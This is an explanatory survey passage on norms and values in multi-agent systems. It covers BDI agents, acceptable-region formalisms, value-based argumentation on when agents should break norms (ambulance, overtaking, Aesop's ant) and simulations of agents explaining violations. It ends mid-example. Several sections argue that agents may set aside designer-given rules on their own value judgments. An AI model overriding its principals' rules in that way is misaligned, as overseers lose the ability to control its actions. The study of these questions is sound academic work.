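# Combining Values and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems

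## What norms and values are, and how agents can use both

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, often on behalf of a person. A self-driving car is an agent, and so is a watch that reports its wearer's heart rate to a clinic. In a multi-agent system, several agents, and often people, act and affect one another. Designers usually keep order in such systems with norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or prohibit an action. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have added values, which are things a person or society considers important across many situations, such as privacy or safety. They do so because people who write norms cannot foresee every case, and a norm written for everyone does not reflect what a particular user cares about.

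Many of the agents in this literature are BDI agents, which represent their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. The design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the states it might try to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The agent normally picks its plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. It separates choosing a plan from carrying it out, so it need not reconsider everything at every step. Because this structure is explicit, designers can add norms or values at specific points, for instance to filter desires or rank plans.

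### The parts of a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The paper explains this definition by contrasting norms with common habits. Many people take milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that other customers do the same, whereas people do insist that others join the queue to order.

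A program needs a stricter definition of a norm, which usually includes a modality (obligation, permission or prohibition), an addressee, an action or goal, a condition under which the norm applies, and often a sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) expresses these parts in a programming language for norms and adds a deadline. In its toy example, a reading above 5 activates a norm that obliges an agent called alice to reach a certain state within three seconds. The reading is 20, and alice misses the deadline. Because alice is not in an emergency, a separate sanction rule creates a fine of 20. A surcharge raises the fine to 200, and a second norm obliges another agent, bob, to apply it within two seconds. If bob fails, the sanction is removal from the system.

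The emergency clause is part of the sanction rule, not the norm, so if alice had been in an emergency, alice would still have broken the norm but would not have been fined. Yan and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing sanctions.

A system can secure compliance with norms through regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or enforcement, which leaves violations possible but attaches consequences to them. A file server that refuses every request from an unauthorised user is an example of regimentation. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) favour enforcement by defining a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms. Under this definition, a rule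 that no agent can break is a constraint rather than a norm. The normative system is the set of norms in force, with any sanctions and priorities.

Regimentation makes compliance certain, but it requires someone who can install the barrier, and it leaves no room for exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives the example of a driver who needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) add that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. They also see a growing temptation to regiment, because barriers are much easier to put up in a digital environment than in the physical world. Regimentation also removes a warning sign, since violations can indicate that a normative system is working badly.

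Even so, most of the BDI designs that Yan and colleagues survey regiment their agents from within. The NoA architecture, for example, excludes any action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. Nu-BDI is more lenient and picks the available plan that violates the norms least. The n-BDI architecture attaches a reward to every act of compliance and a punishment to every violation. Outside the BDI family, Fagundes and colleagues built self-interested agents that compare the expected utility of complying with that of violating, given the severity of the sanction and the probability of detection. Such an agent will break a norm whenever violating it has the higher expected utility. Unless its designer has put more than self-interest into the utilities, it cannot distinguish breaking a norm on a drive to hospital from breaking it on a joyride.

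### Values, and how to compare them

Agent researchers cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values more than any other. His *Understanding values* (2022) lists six features that all values share: they are beliefs tied to feeling, they are goals that motivate action, they are standards for judging actions, people and events, they apply across situations, they are ordered by importance, and their relative importance guides what people do. Applying across situations distinguishes values from norms. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. Because values apply more broadly, they can guide an agent where no norm applies, but their breadth also makes them vague.

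Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction and stimulation conflict with security, conformity and tradition; power and achievement conflict with universalism and benevolence. An older list by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach has eighteen "terminal" values, which are desirable ends of life such as freedom, and eighteen "instrumental" values, which are desirable ways of behaving such as honesty. People taking Rokeach's survey rank the values in each set by importance to them. Neither list includes privacy, which is very important for agents that handle personal data, so designers who need it have to add it.

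An action promotes a value if it serves that value, and demotes it if it sets the value back. Some models record only the direction, while others attach a number. Suppose a watch monitors the heart of a woman who lives alone, and its designer has scored four possible actions on an ordinary day:

| Action | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all data on the watch | 0 | 0 |
| Send heart rate to her doctor | −1 | +3 |
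| Send heart rate and location to her sister | −3 | +6 |
| Send heart rate and location to the ambulance service | −4 | +1 |

The watch still needs a way to decide between privacy and safety. A value ordering ranks the values by importance. The ordering is total if it ranks every pair and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. If the wearer ranks privacy first, and the watch uses safety only to break ties, it keeps the data to itself. If she ranks safety first, it informs her sister. Weights instead let a large gain in one value make up for a loss in another. With equal weights, the sister comes out best, at 3 points against 2 for the doctor. If privacy counts double, the doctor wins with 1 point, while the sister and silence both score 0. Neither strict ranking selects the doctor, the natural compromise. Weighting can select the doctor, but it requires someone to supply the numbers and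 assumes that a point of privacy is comparable to a point of safety.

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner (2025) systematically reviewed the literature. They searched three digital libraries for papers on "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation" and went through the papers of two specialist workshops by hand. Judging relevance by title and abstract, they kept 57 papers from 399 records and answered the same nine questions about each.

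Morgan and Wyner found that papers often use the word "value" without defining it. Some take its meaning for granted, while others present an abstract framework and leave later users to say what the values are. The papers that do offer a definition mostly agree on "abstract principles that guide behaviour", which is still broad. Many cite Schwartz but use only some of his ten values, and so lose the pattern of conflicts between them. Most papers represent a value as an item in a set, often with an ordering over the set. A smaller group uses functions that return a number for each state or action. Four papers do not represent values explicitly. One of these models school placement to improve educational equality, but its program contains only propositions about things like grades and disability, and none about equality. The limitation Morgan and Wyner encountered most often was complexity,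 because comparing many outcomes on many values may take too long for a system that must act in real time.

The review's sample is narrow because it leaves out systems that learn values from data, its search terms miss work that goes by other names, and 16 of the 57 papers come from a single workshop. But these papers are by people who study values, and if even they leave the word undefined, other researchers are unlikely to define it. Osman (2025) similarly argues in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that values in AI have usually been labels, such as "fairness", with no formal meaning. Income inequality alone can be measured with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other measures. Two agents told to reduce inequality could therefore use different measures, choose different policies, and both show that they had obeyed.

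### Norms as a region, values as a direction

Sileno and Zurek (2026) give the clearest formal statement of how norms differ from values. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, they treat norms as constraints to satisfy and values as quantities to maximise. Conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, whereas it can promote a value to varying degrees.

In their notation, $s$ is the state the agent is in and $a$ an action. The norms label pairs of state and action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory, though they may leave some pairs without a label. From the labels the designer derives an acceptable region, $AR$, in one of two ways. Under a permissive default, everything the norms do not forbid is acceptable. Under a restrictive default, only what the norms expressly permit or oblige is acceptable. A value function $v(s,a)$ then gives the degree to which the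 action promotes the value in that state, and the agent picks

$$a^*(s) = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

that is, the action with the highest value among those inside the region. With several values, a further function first combines them into one score, for example by a weighted sum. If the region contains every action, the agent cares only about value. If $v$ is zero everywhere, it cares only about compliance, and any acceptable action will do.

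Suppose the watch's norms permit it to keep its data and to send the heart rate to the doctor, but forbid it to send the wearer's location to any outside organisation. No norm mentions the sister. With equal weights and a permissive default, the watch informs the sister, because this action's 3 points are the highest score in the region. Under a restrictive default, informing the sister falls outside the region, so the watch informs the doctor. The scores and norms are the same in both cases. The outcome differs because the two defaults treat actions that no norm mentions differently, and in an open environment most actions will be of this kind.

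Neither default alone makes an obligation binding, because an obligatory action can share the region with alternatives that score higher. The designer also has to specify that an obligation to do one thing rules out the alternatives. Sileno and Zurek leave this to the choice of deontic axioms, the logical rules that connect obligation, permission and prohibition.

Sometimes the acceptable region is empty. The clinic's contract may require the watch to send a reading every evening at nine, while the wearer's own rule forbids sending any data out of the house after eight. Each source of norms has an acceptable region in that state, but the two regions do not overlap. Sileno and Zurek interpret an empty region as an unresolved conflict of norms. Doing nothing does not avoid the conflict, because inaction is also a choice and here it breaks the contract.

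A region that is consistent but excludes the best action is more troubling. Suppose the wearer collapses, so that alerting the ambulance service scores +10 for safety instead of +1, for a total of 6, while the other scores stay the same. The norm about location still forbids alerting the ambulance service, so the watch takes the highest-scoring action in its region and sends a message to the sister. Sileno and Zurek acknowledge the problem and conclude that somebody must keep assessing whether the norms are still adequate.

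A hard boundary also fits badly with how people hold norms. Malle and colleagues found that English speakers largely agree on how to order expressions of prohibition, from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". They propose giving each norm a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). A model with a hard boundary excludes a frowned-upon action as completely as a forbidden one. Sileno and Zurek note that one can recast constraints as violations to minimise, which would allow for degrees, but their main formula does not do this. They describe their formalisation as a sketch and have not built or tested an agent based on it.

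### Three ways to join norms and values

The formula describes the most cautious combination, in which the agent uses values to choose among the actions that the norms permit. The agent never breaks a norm because of its values, even if the designer has scored them badly. This suits a setting where the norms are sound and cover most situations, but it fails in the case of the woman who has collapsed.

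An agent can also use values to decide whether to obey a norm. Sileno and Zurek include a function that takes the conflicting norms, the values and the current state, and returns rules about which norms give way, so that the region is no longer empty. They mention thresholds as one way to control such overrides. For example, the watch might set a norm aside only when the best forbidden action scores more than two points above the best acceptable one. On an ordinary day, the ambulance service scores six points below the sister, so the norm holds. After the collapse, it scores three points above her, so the norm gives way. Morgan and Wyner note that the designers of norms cannot fully anticipate such exceptions. However, this method depends on accurate scores. A watch that overestimates the medical risk will hand over the wearer's location for no good reason, even if it applies the threshold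 correctly.

An agent can judge a norm separately from deciding whether to obey it. In Sileno and Zurek's scheme, an agent has a minimum level for each value. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action reaches every minimum, strongly unacceptable if it reaches none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. With minimums of −2 for privacy and 0 for safety, the watch would find an obligation to inform the doctor strongly acceptable. An obligation to inform the sister would be only weakly acceptable, because informing her scores −3 for privacy, which is below the minimum, but the watch might still comply with both obligations.

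Finally, values can generate the norms. Sileno and Zurek show the simplest method, which is to prohibit every action that scores below a chosen minimum. Applied to the watch on an ordinary day, with equal weights and a minimum of zero, this method produces one prohibition, on sending data to the ambulance service. For a whole society of agents, Osman describes methods that assess a norm by how far it promotes a value in the future states it leads to, and then search for the norms that do best. An agent can follow generated norms without weighing values each time it acts, but the norms can be wrong in situations their designer did not consider. This prohibition was right for the ordinary day, but unless someone limits it to such days, it will also apply when the wearer collapses.

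## Deciding when to break a norm by arguing from values

A norm that forbids a watch from alerting the ambulance service after its wearer collapses has stopped serving its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that agents in open settings, where designers cannot list every situation in advance, must be able to recognise such cases and break the norm.

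In an example borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, bollards keep vehicles out of a park. A designer can use model checking, an exhaustive computer search through the states of a model, to prove that no vehicle will ever get in. Then someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, and the bollards stop the ambulance, endangering one of the people the ban was meant to protect. The proof was correct, but only for a model without heart attacks.

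Replacing the bollards with written principles does not solve the problem, because the duty to give medical help then conflicts with the ban on vehicles. Sanctions can make the problem worse. An earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, *When and How to Violate Norms* (2016), distinguishes sanctions that act as a charge, like a library fine, from sanctions meant to deter, which discourage justified violations along with all the others. The authority can waive the penalty afterwards, but only if it agrees that the violation was justified, and the paper mentions Gandhi and Mandela as people who could not count on that.

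They conclude that an agent must be able to work out what to do without relying on norms. If norms were its only reasons for acting, it would have no grounds for breaking one. In their view, a BDI agent's desires do not provide those grounds, because the desires usually come from a fixed list. The agent can report which desire is active but not why it has that desire.

Bench-Capon and Modgil follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that sensible people think hard about a difficult moral question once and then keep the answer in a form general enough to reuse. On this view, a norm is a stored conclusion and values are the reasons behind it. When an agent finds good reason to break a norm, it can store that conclusion as an exception, so it doesn't have to reason from scratch every time.

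### From joint actions to arguments

The model starts with a map of possible situations, an action-based alternating transition system, which Wooldridge and van der Hoek introduced in 2005. It has a finite set of states $Q$, each described by the basic propositions that are true in it. The agents move from state to state by joint actions, which consist of one action from each agent at the same moment, with no suggestion that they are cooperating. If $J$ is the set of joint actions, the function

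$$\tau : Q \times J \to Q$$

gives the state that each joint action leads to, wherever that joint action is possible. The model needs joint actions because an agent seldom controls the outcome alone. Whether a driver can safely pull out depends on what the oncoming car does.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon added values to this structure in 2007. The extended system has a set of values $V$ and a function

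$$\delta : Q \times Q \times V \to \{+, -, =\}$$

which labels each step between two states as promoting a value, demoting it or leaving it neutral. The labels belong to steps because what matters is the change. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, point out that reaching a state in which one has $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

An argumentation scheme, a template for arguments, then turns the labels into reasons. Its basic form is "In the current circumstances, I should perform this action to bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal and promote a value." Bench-Capon and Modgil list twelve variants. Some support an action because it achieves or preserves something, or makes a gain possible on the next move. Others oppose an action because it removes something of value or risks its loss. A further two cover actions that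 promote or demote a value simply by being performed.

Each argument can be challenged with critical questions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account has seventeen, including whether the circumstances are as the agent believes, whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value, and whether the other agents will do their part in the joint action. The agent deals with these questions in stages. It first formulates the problem by building the transition system, then decides what it believes about the current state and what others will do, and finally chooses between the arguments.

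### Which arguments survive

To choose, the agent needs a rule for accepting some arguments and rejecting others. In the standard theory, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, an argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. If a framework has only two arguments and they attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and the theory gives no reason to pick either.

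Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, supplies a reason by attaching a value to every argument. He calls a ranking of the values an audience, a term from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the strength of an argument depends on whom it addresses. An attack now succeeds, and so becomes a defeat, only under a condition. For a given audience,

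$$A \text{ defeats } B \iff A \text{ attacks } B \text{ and } val(B) \not\succ val(A)$$

where $val(A)$ is the value behind argument $A$ and $\succ$ means "ranks above". An attack therefore fails if the attacked argument has the higher value. It succeeds if the attacker's value is higher, if the two values are the same, or if the audience has not ranked them.

Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, provided no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. In a cycle with two or more values, some argument with the lowest-ranked value must attack one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once every cycle is broken, the agent accepts all the arguments that nothing defeats, discards the arguments these defeat, and repeats with what remains.

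The proof assumes an audience that ranks all the values in the cycle. If two arguments attack each other and the audience has not ranked their values, both attacks succeed and there are again two extensions. This matters because Bench-Capon and Modgil think morality may fix only a partial ordering of values.

### The ant's choice

The main example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each insect either plays or works, and working produces a surplus of food for the winter. Five digits describe a state: whether the ant is alive, whether the grasshopper is alive, how much food each has (0, 1 or 2), and whether it is summer. The story starts at 11001, with both alive, neither having any food, and the summer ahead. If both work, they reach 11220, with plenty for each in winter. In the fable the ant works while the grasshopper plays, and in winter the grasshopper asks for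 food. The ant can give or refuse, and it refuses, so the grasshopper dies. The same diagram fits the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which the father gives.

Bench-Capon and Modgil consider four reasons that bear on the ant's decision. Refusing protects the ant's own pleasure, since it keeps the surplus for a feast, and it can also promote justice, since the grasshopper chose not to work. Giving saves the grasshopper's life, and it can also promote mercy. Every argument for giving attacks every argument for refusing, and the other way round. The outcome depends on which values the ant recognises and how it ranks them:

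| Values recognised, highest first | What the ant does | Norm this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Own pleasure, grasshopper's life | Refuses | A ban on giving food, for selfish reasons |
| Grasshopper's life, own pleasure | Gives | A duty to give food |
| Justice, grasshopper's life, own pleasure | Refuses | A ban on giving food, as punishment for idleness |
| Mercy, justice, grasshopper's life, own pleasure | Gives | A duty to meet a first request for food |

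In the third row, no attack on the justice argument succeeds, and it defeats the argument from the grasshopper's life. The argument from the ant's own pleasure then survives too, even though it ranks lower, because only the argument from the grasshopper's life could have defeated it. The ant therefore has two reasons for the same act, one based on justice and the other on its own pleasure.

Bench-Capon and Modgil bring in justice because they regard the first row as immoral. In their view, agents should not rank a minor value of their own above an important value of someone else's. They support the stricter norm with simulations by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish. If playing in summer is forbidden, refusing food is the penalty that keeps the ban in force. *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, an earlier workshop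 paper by Bench-Capon, compares this with the main ethical theories. Consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all support the duty to work in summer, but a consequentialist would find refusing food hard to defend, because the grasshopper dies.

The norm in the last row allows mercy only once. A fixed ordering of values cannot produce this limit, since an ant that always ranks mercy above justice will feed the grasshopper every winter. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore add a record of past violations to the state. The ant can then treat a second offence differently, for instance by putting justice first if the grasshopper has already been shown mercy.

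How the actions are described matters as much as how the values are ordered. If the ant enjoyed the grasshopper's singing all summer, food is payment for a service, so justice favours giving it. An ant that ranks justice first would then give food that it would refuse under the other description.

With this much freedom, the method can justify very different societies. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine agents powerful enough to demand food from the rest. If culture ranks above bodily pleasure, and only the powerful have leisure for culture, the values support one norm obliging the powerful to pursue the arts and another obliging everyone else to work for them. Adding deference as a value gives the workers a reason to accept the arrangement. This is a plausible account of how feudal societies justified themselves. The example also shows that a norm can be consistently argued from values without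 being a good norm.

### Passing a parked car

The second example concerns a single decision to break a rule. Drivers in Britain must keep to the left, a rule that serves progress and safety. A car meets a stationary obstacle in its lane while another car approaches, and both could stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil work out which values each one demotes:

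| Own car | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Any action | Own progress and safety |
| Stops | Any action | Own progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | Progress and safety of both drivers |
| Changes lane | Stops | Other driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | Other driver's progress and safety |

If either car mounts the pavement, it may also hit pedestrians.

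Every way of obeying the rule has a bad result here, so the agent should consider breaking it. Continuing or slowing ends in a collision with the obstacle, and stopping gives up progress, one of the values the rule is meant to serve. But pulling out is harmless only if the other driver stops, so the decision depends on the critical question of whether others will do their part. The agent can argue about this, for example by claiming that the other driver is unlikely to be reckless enough to keep going, or it can calculate an expected value. Bench-Capon and Modgil think most people would stop and wait.

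If the road ahead is clear, the agent should pull out, because changing lane then puts nobody at risk and keeps the car moving. Mounting the pavement would also get the car past the obstacle, but it might injure a pedestrian, even if one is unlikely to be there. The agent therefore learns both that it should break the rule and how best to break it.

Passing a parked car is a mild violation, since ordinary traffic law allows it. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately count any departure from the main rule as a violation, even if the law makes an exception for it. The example also shows that the rule has no weight of its own in the model, so on a clear road the agent loses nothing by breaking it. A designer who thinks respect for the law matters in itself has to add it as another value with its own place in the ordering.

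### What the labels leave out

The model's first weakness is in formulating the problem, before the agent weighs any values. Bollards were criticised because designers cannot foresee heart attacks, but an agent that reasons from a transition system also needs a state in which someone is having a heart attack, and labels for the steps that lead out of it. Bench-Capon and Modgil assign this work to the problem formulation stage. They do it by hand in their examples and do not describe an implemented agent that could do it in an emergency. They also do not give a test for when an agent should stop following its stored norms and start thinking, although an agent that checks every norm against its values every time saves no effort by having norms.

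The labels are also coarse. The watch's designer gave quite different scores to informing the doctor, the sister and the ambulance service, but Bench-Capon and Modgil's model would label all three actions the same way, with a minus for privacy and a plus for safety. A watch that ranks safety first could not use these labels to choose among them.

When a step affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil compare only the most preferred of them, so a slight gain in the top value can justify large losses in all the others. They acknowledge this and cite earlier work on sets of values and on degrees of promotion, but say that researchers have not agreed on the best approach and that the general principle does not depend on which one is used. This is a fair defence of the claim that agents can use values to decide whether to break a norm. It is a weaker defence of the claim that they can use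 values to decide how best to break it, because two violations will often demote the same value by very different amounts. For example, a scraped wing and a head-on crash both count as a minus for safety. Other models assign numbers to values for this reason.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon had already made the labels more flexible in *States, goals and values*, though the 2017 paper keeps the simple version. In the original model, a goal was a list of basic propositions, so there was only one way to satisfy it, and the model gave no justification for the labels. *States, goals and values* adds definitions from which an agent can derive whether a goal holds in a state, and replaces $\delta$ with a small logic program. Under each rule, a value goes up or down if a certain goal holds, or does not hold, before and after the step.

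Agents can then argue over the labels. In one example, Mary and Jane could each take a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners. They agree on the facts and share values. Jane goes because her rules count success as promoting happiness. Mary's rules count separation as demoting happiness, so she stays if she ranks happiness above money. Each can question the other's rule. The ant and the grasshopper could likewise debate whether refusing to give food is just.

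The rules can also include thresholds, which deal with part of the problem of degree. Some people always want more money, while others stop caring once they have enough. Atkinson and Bench-Capon show that this difference can matter more than the value ordering. If every worker already has enough money and leisure, higher pay attracts only those who always want more money to overtime. A pay cut can attract the others, because it takes them below their threshold. But a threshold only determines whether a change counts, so two gains that both count are still treated as equal, whatever their size.

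Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, extend the approach from single steps to whole plans by combining it with modal logic, which here expresses what will be true after an action. They write

$$VT, s \models_{+v} \Box_{\alpha_1} \Box_{\alpha_2} \cdots \Box_{\alpha_n}\, p$$

to mean that in the labelled transition system $VT$, starting from state $s$, the actions $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_n$ achieve the goal $p$, and at least one of them promotes the value $v$. A matching formula with $-v$ covers demotion. A program can check such formulas automatically, and each one that holds becomes an argument for or against the plan. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan.

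The example is a robot that has to reach a pharmacy. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third. It can cut through a neighbour's garden, which demotes the neighbour's privacy. It can keep to the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk, which promotes privacy but demotes safety. Or it can keep to the path and use the crosswalk, which promotes both privacy and safety, but then it has to step into water, which is bad for its condition. The robot chooses the third route because the argument from safety defeats the argument from good condition.

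Luo and colleagues prove that their method always favours promoting the most preferred value, so extending it to plans does not solve the problem of the top value. If safety came first, the robot would step into the water even if that destroyed it. Under their definitions, only a plan that promotes some value has an argument in its favour. Oddly, the method therefore never recommends a harmless plan that promotes nothing, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Luo and colleagues also give the robot a single goal and leave the actions of other agents for future work, so the framework cannot yet handle the oncoming car.

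### Which value orderings are acceptable

The agent's choices depend on how it orders values, so someone has to decide which orderings are acceptable. Bench-Capon and Modgil want the choices to be acceptable to the agent's society, and propose to find the ordering in that society's own decisions and stories. Courts often decide hard cases by preferring one value to another, and a program called AGATHA searches for the theory, including a value ordering, that best explains a set of past cases. Another method starts from the arguments that a society accepts and works back to the audiences that would accept them. Fables and parables are also useful, because they were written to recommend particular orderings. Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks let agents argue for the orderings themselves, by allowing an argument to attack the attack of one argument on another.

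Bench-Capon and Modgil decline to use machine learning here. They argue that it finds rules with plenty of support in the data, whereas the cases that matter for breaking norms are exceptions. In law, a single decision by the right court can create an exception.

These sources do not always agree, and some are poor guides. Bench-Capon and Modgil's two stories support opposite answers to the same request for food. Courts have also enforced orderings that few would now defend. *When and How to Violate Norms* mentions that people who stole food in Victorian England were transported to penal colonies. An agent that took its ordering from those cases would rank property above a starving person's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that legal orderings change as society does, but offer no independent test for telling a bad ordering from one that is merely unusual.

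Bench-Capon and Modgil rule out some orderings of values. An agent may not put its own lesser values above the more important values of others, and if life ranks first, it should not matter whose life it is. The second requirement causes a problem for the formal model. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing, and then the harvest fails, leaving enough food for only one of them. The arguments for keeping the food and for handing it over both appeal to the value of life. If the ant may not rank its own life differently from the grasshopper's, the two arguments form a cycle with a single value, and the model no longer guarantees a single answer. Bench-Capon regarded such cycles as a sign of flawed reasoning, but here the reasoning seems sound and the situation is a dilemma. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that the ant could justify either choice.

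Several orderings may therefore be acceptable at once. Bench-Capon and Modgil see this as an advantage, because giving every agent the same ordering would impose the designer's morality on all of them, and agents with different orderings could fill different social roles. These agents would also break different norms. Later simulations have tested whether giving reasons for a violation helps others accept it.

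For some decisions, the ordering of values makes no difference. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and illustrates this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. The first argument, based on life, is that he was justified. The second, based on property, is that he infringed Carla's rights. The third, also based on property, is that he did not infringe them if he compensates her. The third argument defeats the second under any ordering, so everyone can agree that Hal was justified.

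A fourth argument, based on the value of life, is that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. It attacks the demand for compensation. An audience that ranks life first drops the demand and one that ranks property first keeps it, but both still accept that Hal could take the insulin. An agent in his position could therefore break the norm against taking other people's property without deciding which value matters more. It would need to rank the values only to decide whether it owed Carla anything.

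Checking that every audience agrees can take a lot of computation, because in the worst case the agent has to try every ordering of the values. Two values have two orderings, but the eight values in one of Bench-Capon and Modgil's more complex societies have 40,320. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, and shows that the agent can stop following a line of argument as soon as a value repeats.

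## Explaining a broken norm by the values behind it

When an agent breaks a norm for a good reason, others who see only the violation may still punish the agent. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a society of agents that give one another reasons, called rationales, for their actions. They wanted to find out whether it helps to choose rationales based on the values of the agents involved. Exanna is their design for an agent that does this.

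In one example, Alice wears a mask in an office during a pandemic and notices that Bella does not. Bella could explain that the office is safe and that masks give her eczema. If both women care about health, the first reason is enough, and Bella can keep her skin condition to herself.

Every agent in this simulation gives reasons, so the simulation cannot show whether giving a reason works better than giving none. An earlier simulation with a very similar learning method makes that comparison.

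### Giving a reason or staying silent

*Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether to ring or silence their owners' phones. A ringing phone can disturb people nearby, whose agents may respond with a sanction. Some agents explain themselves by listing the norms that supported their decision, such as "always ring an urgent call". A nearby person's agent weighs the listed norms that it also follows against the norm that was broken, and imposes no sanction if it would have done the same. Other agents learn norms in the same way but never explain their decisions.

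The main measure was cohesion, the share of interactions in which the agents affected saw the action as complying with the norms. Agrawal and colleagues varied how much weight agents gave to the interests of others:

| Society | Cohesion, silent agents | Cohesion, explaining agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (own interests only) | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| Pragmatic (everyone's equally) | 55.6% | 88.8% |
| Considerate (others' only) | 69.7% | 77.5% |
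| Mixed | 57.5% | 77.7% |

Explaining helped in every society, but partly because the payoffs reward it. When a phone rings in the library, a neighbour normally loses 1 point, but gains 1 point instead if the neighbour's agent accepts the explanation. In the pragmatic society, more than 90% of the explaining agents learned to ring for every call, wherever they were. The silent agents learned more cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls. The higher cohesion therefore came with more ringing in libraries and meetings.

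Agrawal and colleagues suggested that later agents should reveal less private information and take values into account. Tzeng and colleagues' simulation does both.

### A society that argues about masks

The society has 200 agents. At each step, an agent moves to a home, an office, a party, the park or the hospital, and has a 50% chance of meeting another agent there. It then decides whether to wear a mask, gives a rationale and receives a reaction. Half the agents care only about health, and the other half care only about freedom, which here means following one's own preference about masks.

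Tzeng and colleagues expressed the expectation about masks in each place as a payoff rather than a written rule. An agent wearing a mask gains 0.5 points in the hospital and 0.25 in the office, but loses 0.25 at home or at a party and 0.5 in the park. The payoffs for not wearing one are the same size with the opposite sign. A rule counts as an emerged norm once more than 90% of agents adopt it.

Values add further payoffs. For freedom, following one's preference gains 1 point and going against it loses 1. For health, wearing a mask gains 1 point where the risk of infection is high, and going without loses 1. Where there is no risk, the choice makes no difference to health. The agent weights these payoffs by how important each value is to it, with weights that sum to 1, and adds them up.

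The other agent's reaction also counts. Acceptance adds 1 point from a family member, 0.75 from a friend, 0.5 from a colleague and 0.25 from a stranger, and rejection subtracts the same amount.

Tzeng and colleagues compared three versions of this society. In Share-All, agents reveal everything they know about the situation, which leaves them no privacy. Share-Rules therefore limits the rationale to the rules behind the decision. In Exanna, agents also give their rules but leave out some of the private facts in them.

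### How an agent learns its rules

The agents learn through XCS, a method that evolves if-then rules by trial and error. One rule might be "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, wear no mask". Each rule has a predicted reward and a fitness score based on how accurate its predictions have been, so a rule that reliably predicts a bad result can have a high fitness score.

When an agent decides, it collects the rules whose conditions hold. If there are too few, it creates one from the facts of the situation. For each rule, it multiplies the fitness, the predicted reward and the number of copies it holds. It then adds up the results for each action and usually takes the action with the highest total, but sometimes it acts at random to discover something new.

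Suppose two rules favour wearing a mask, with fitness 0.3 and 0.8, and both predict a reward of 0.2. Two other rules favour not wearing one, with fitness 0.7 and 0.2, and both predict a reward of 0.5. With one copy of each rule, wearing a mask scores 0.22 and not wearing one scores 0.45, so the agent doesn't wear a mask.

After receiving its reward, the agent corrects the rules that supported its choice by moving each prediction a tenth of the way towards the result. A rule that predicted 0.5 when the result was −0.5 will predict 0.4 next time. The agent also creates new rules from the fittest ones by mixing their conditions and adding or deleting some. A general rule replaces a specific one if it predicts better. For example, "no mask if the risk is low" can replace "no mask if the risk is low and I am with a friend". When the agent has too many rules, it deletes unfit ones.

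### One encounter, from decision to reaction

In a second set of runs, Tzeng and colleagues gave every agent both values, weighting the main one 0.7 and the other 0.3. Suppose Bella's agent and Alice's agent both give health the higher weight and meet as colleagues in an office. Bella's agent prefers not to wear a mask and believes there is no risk.

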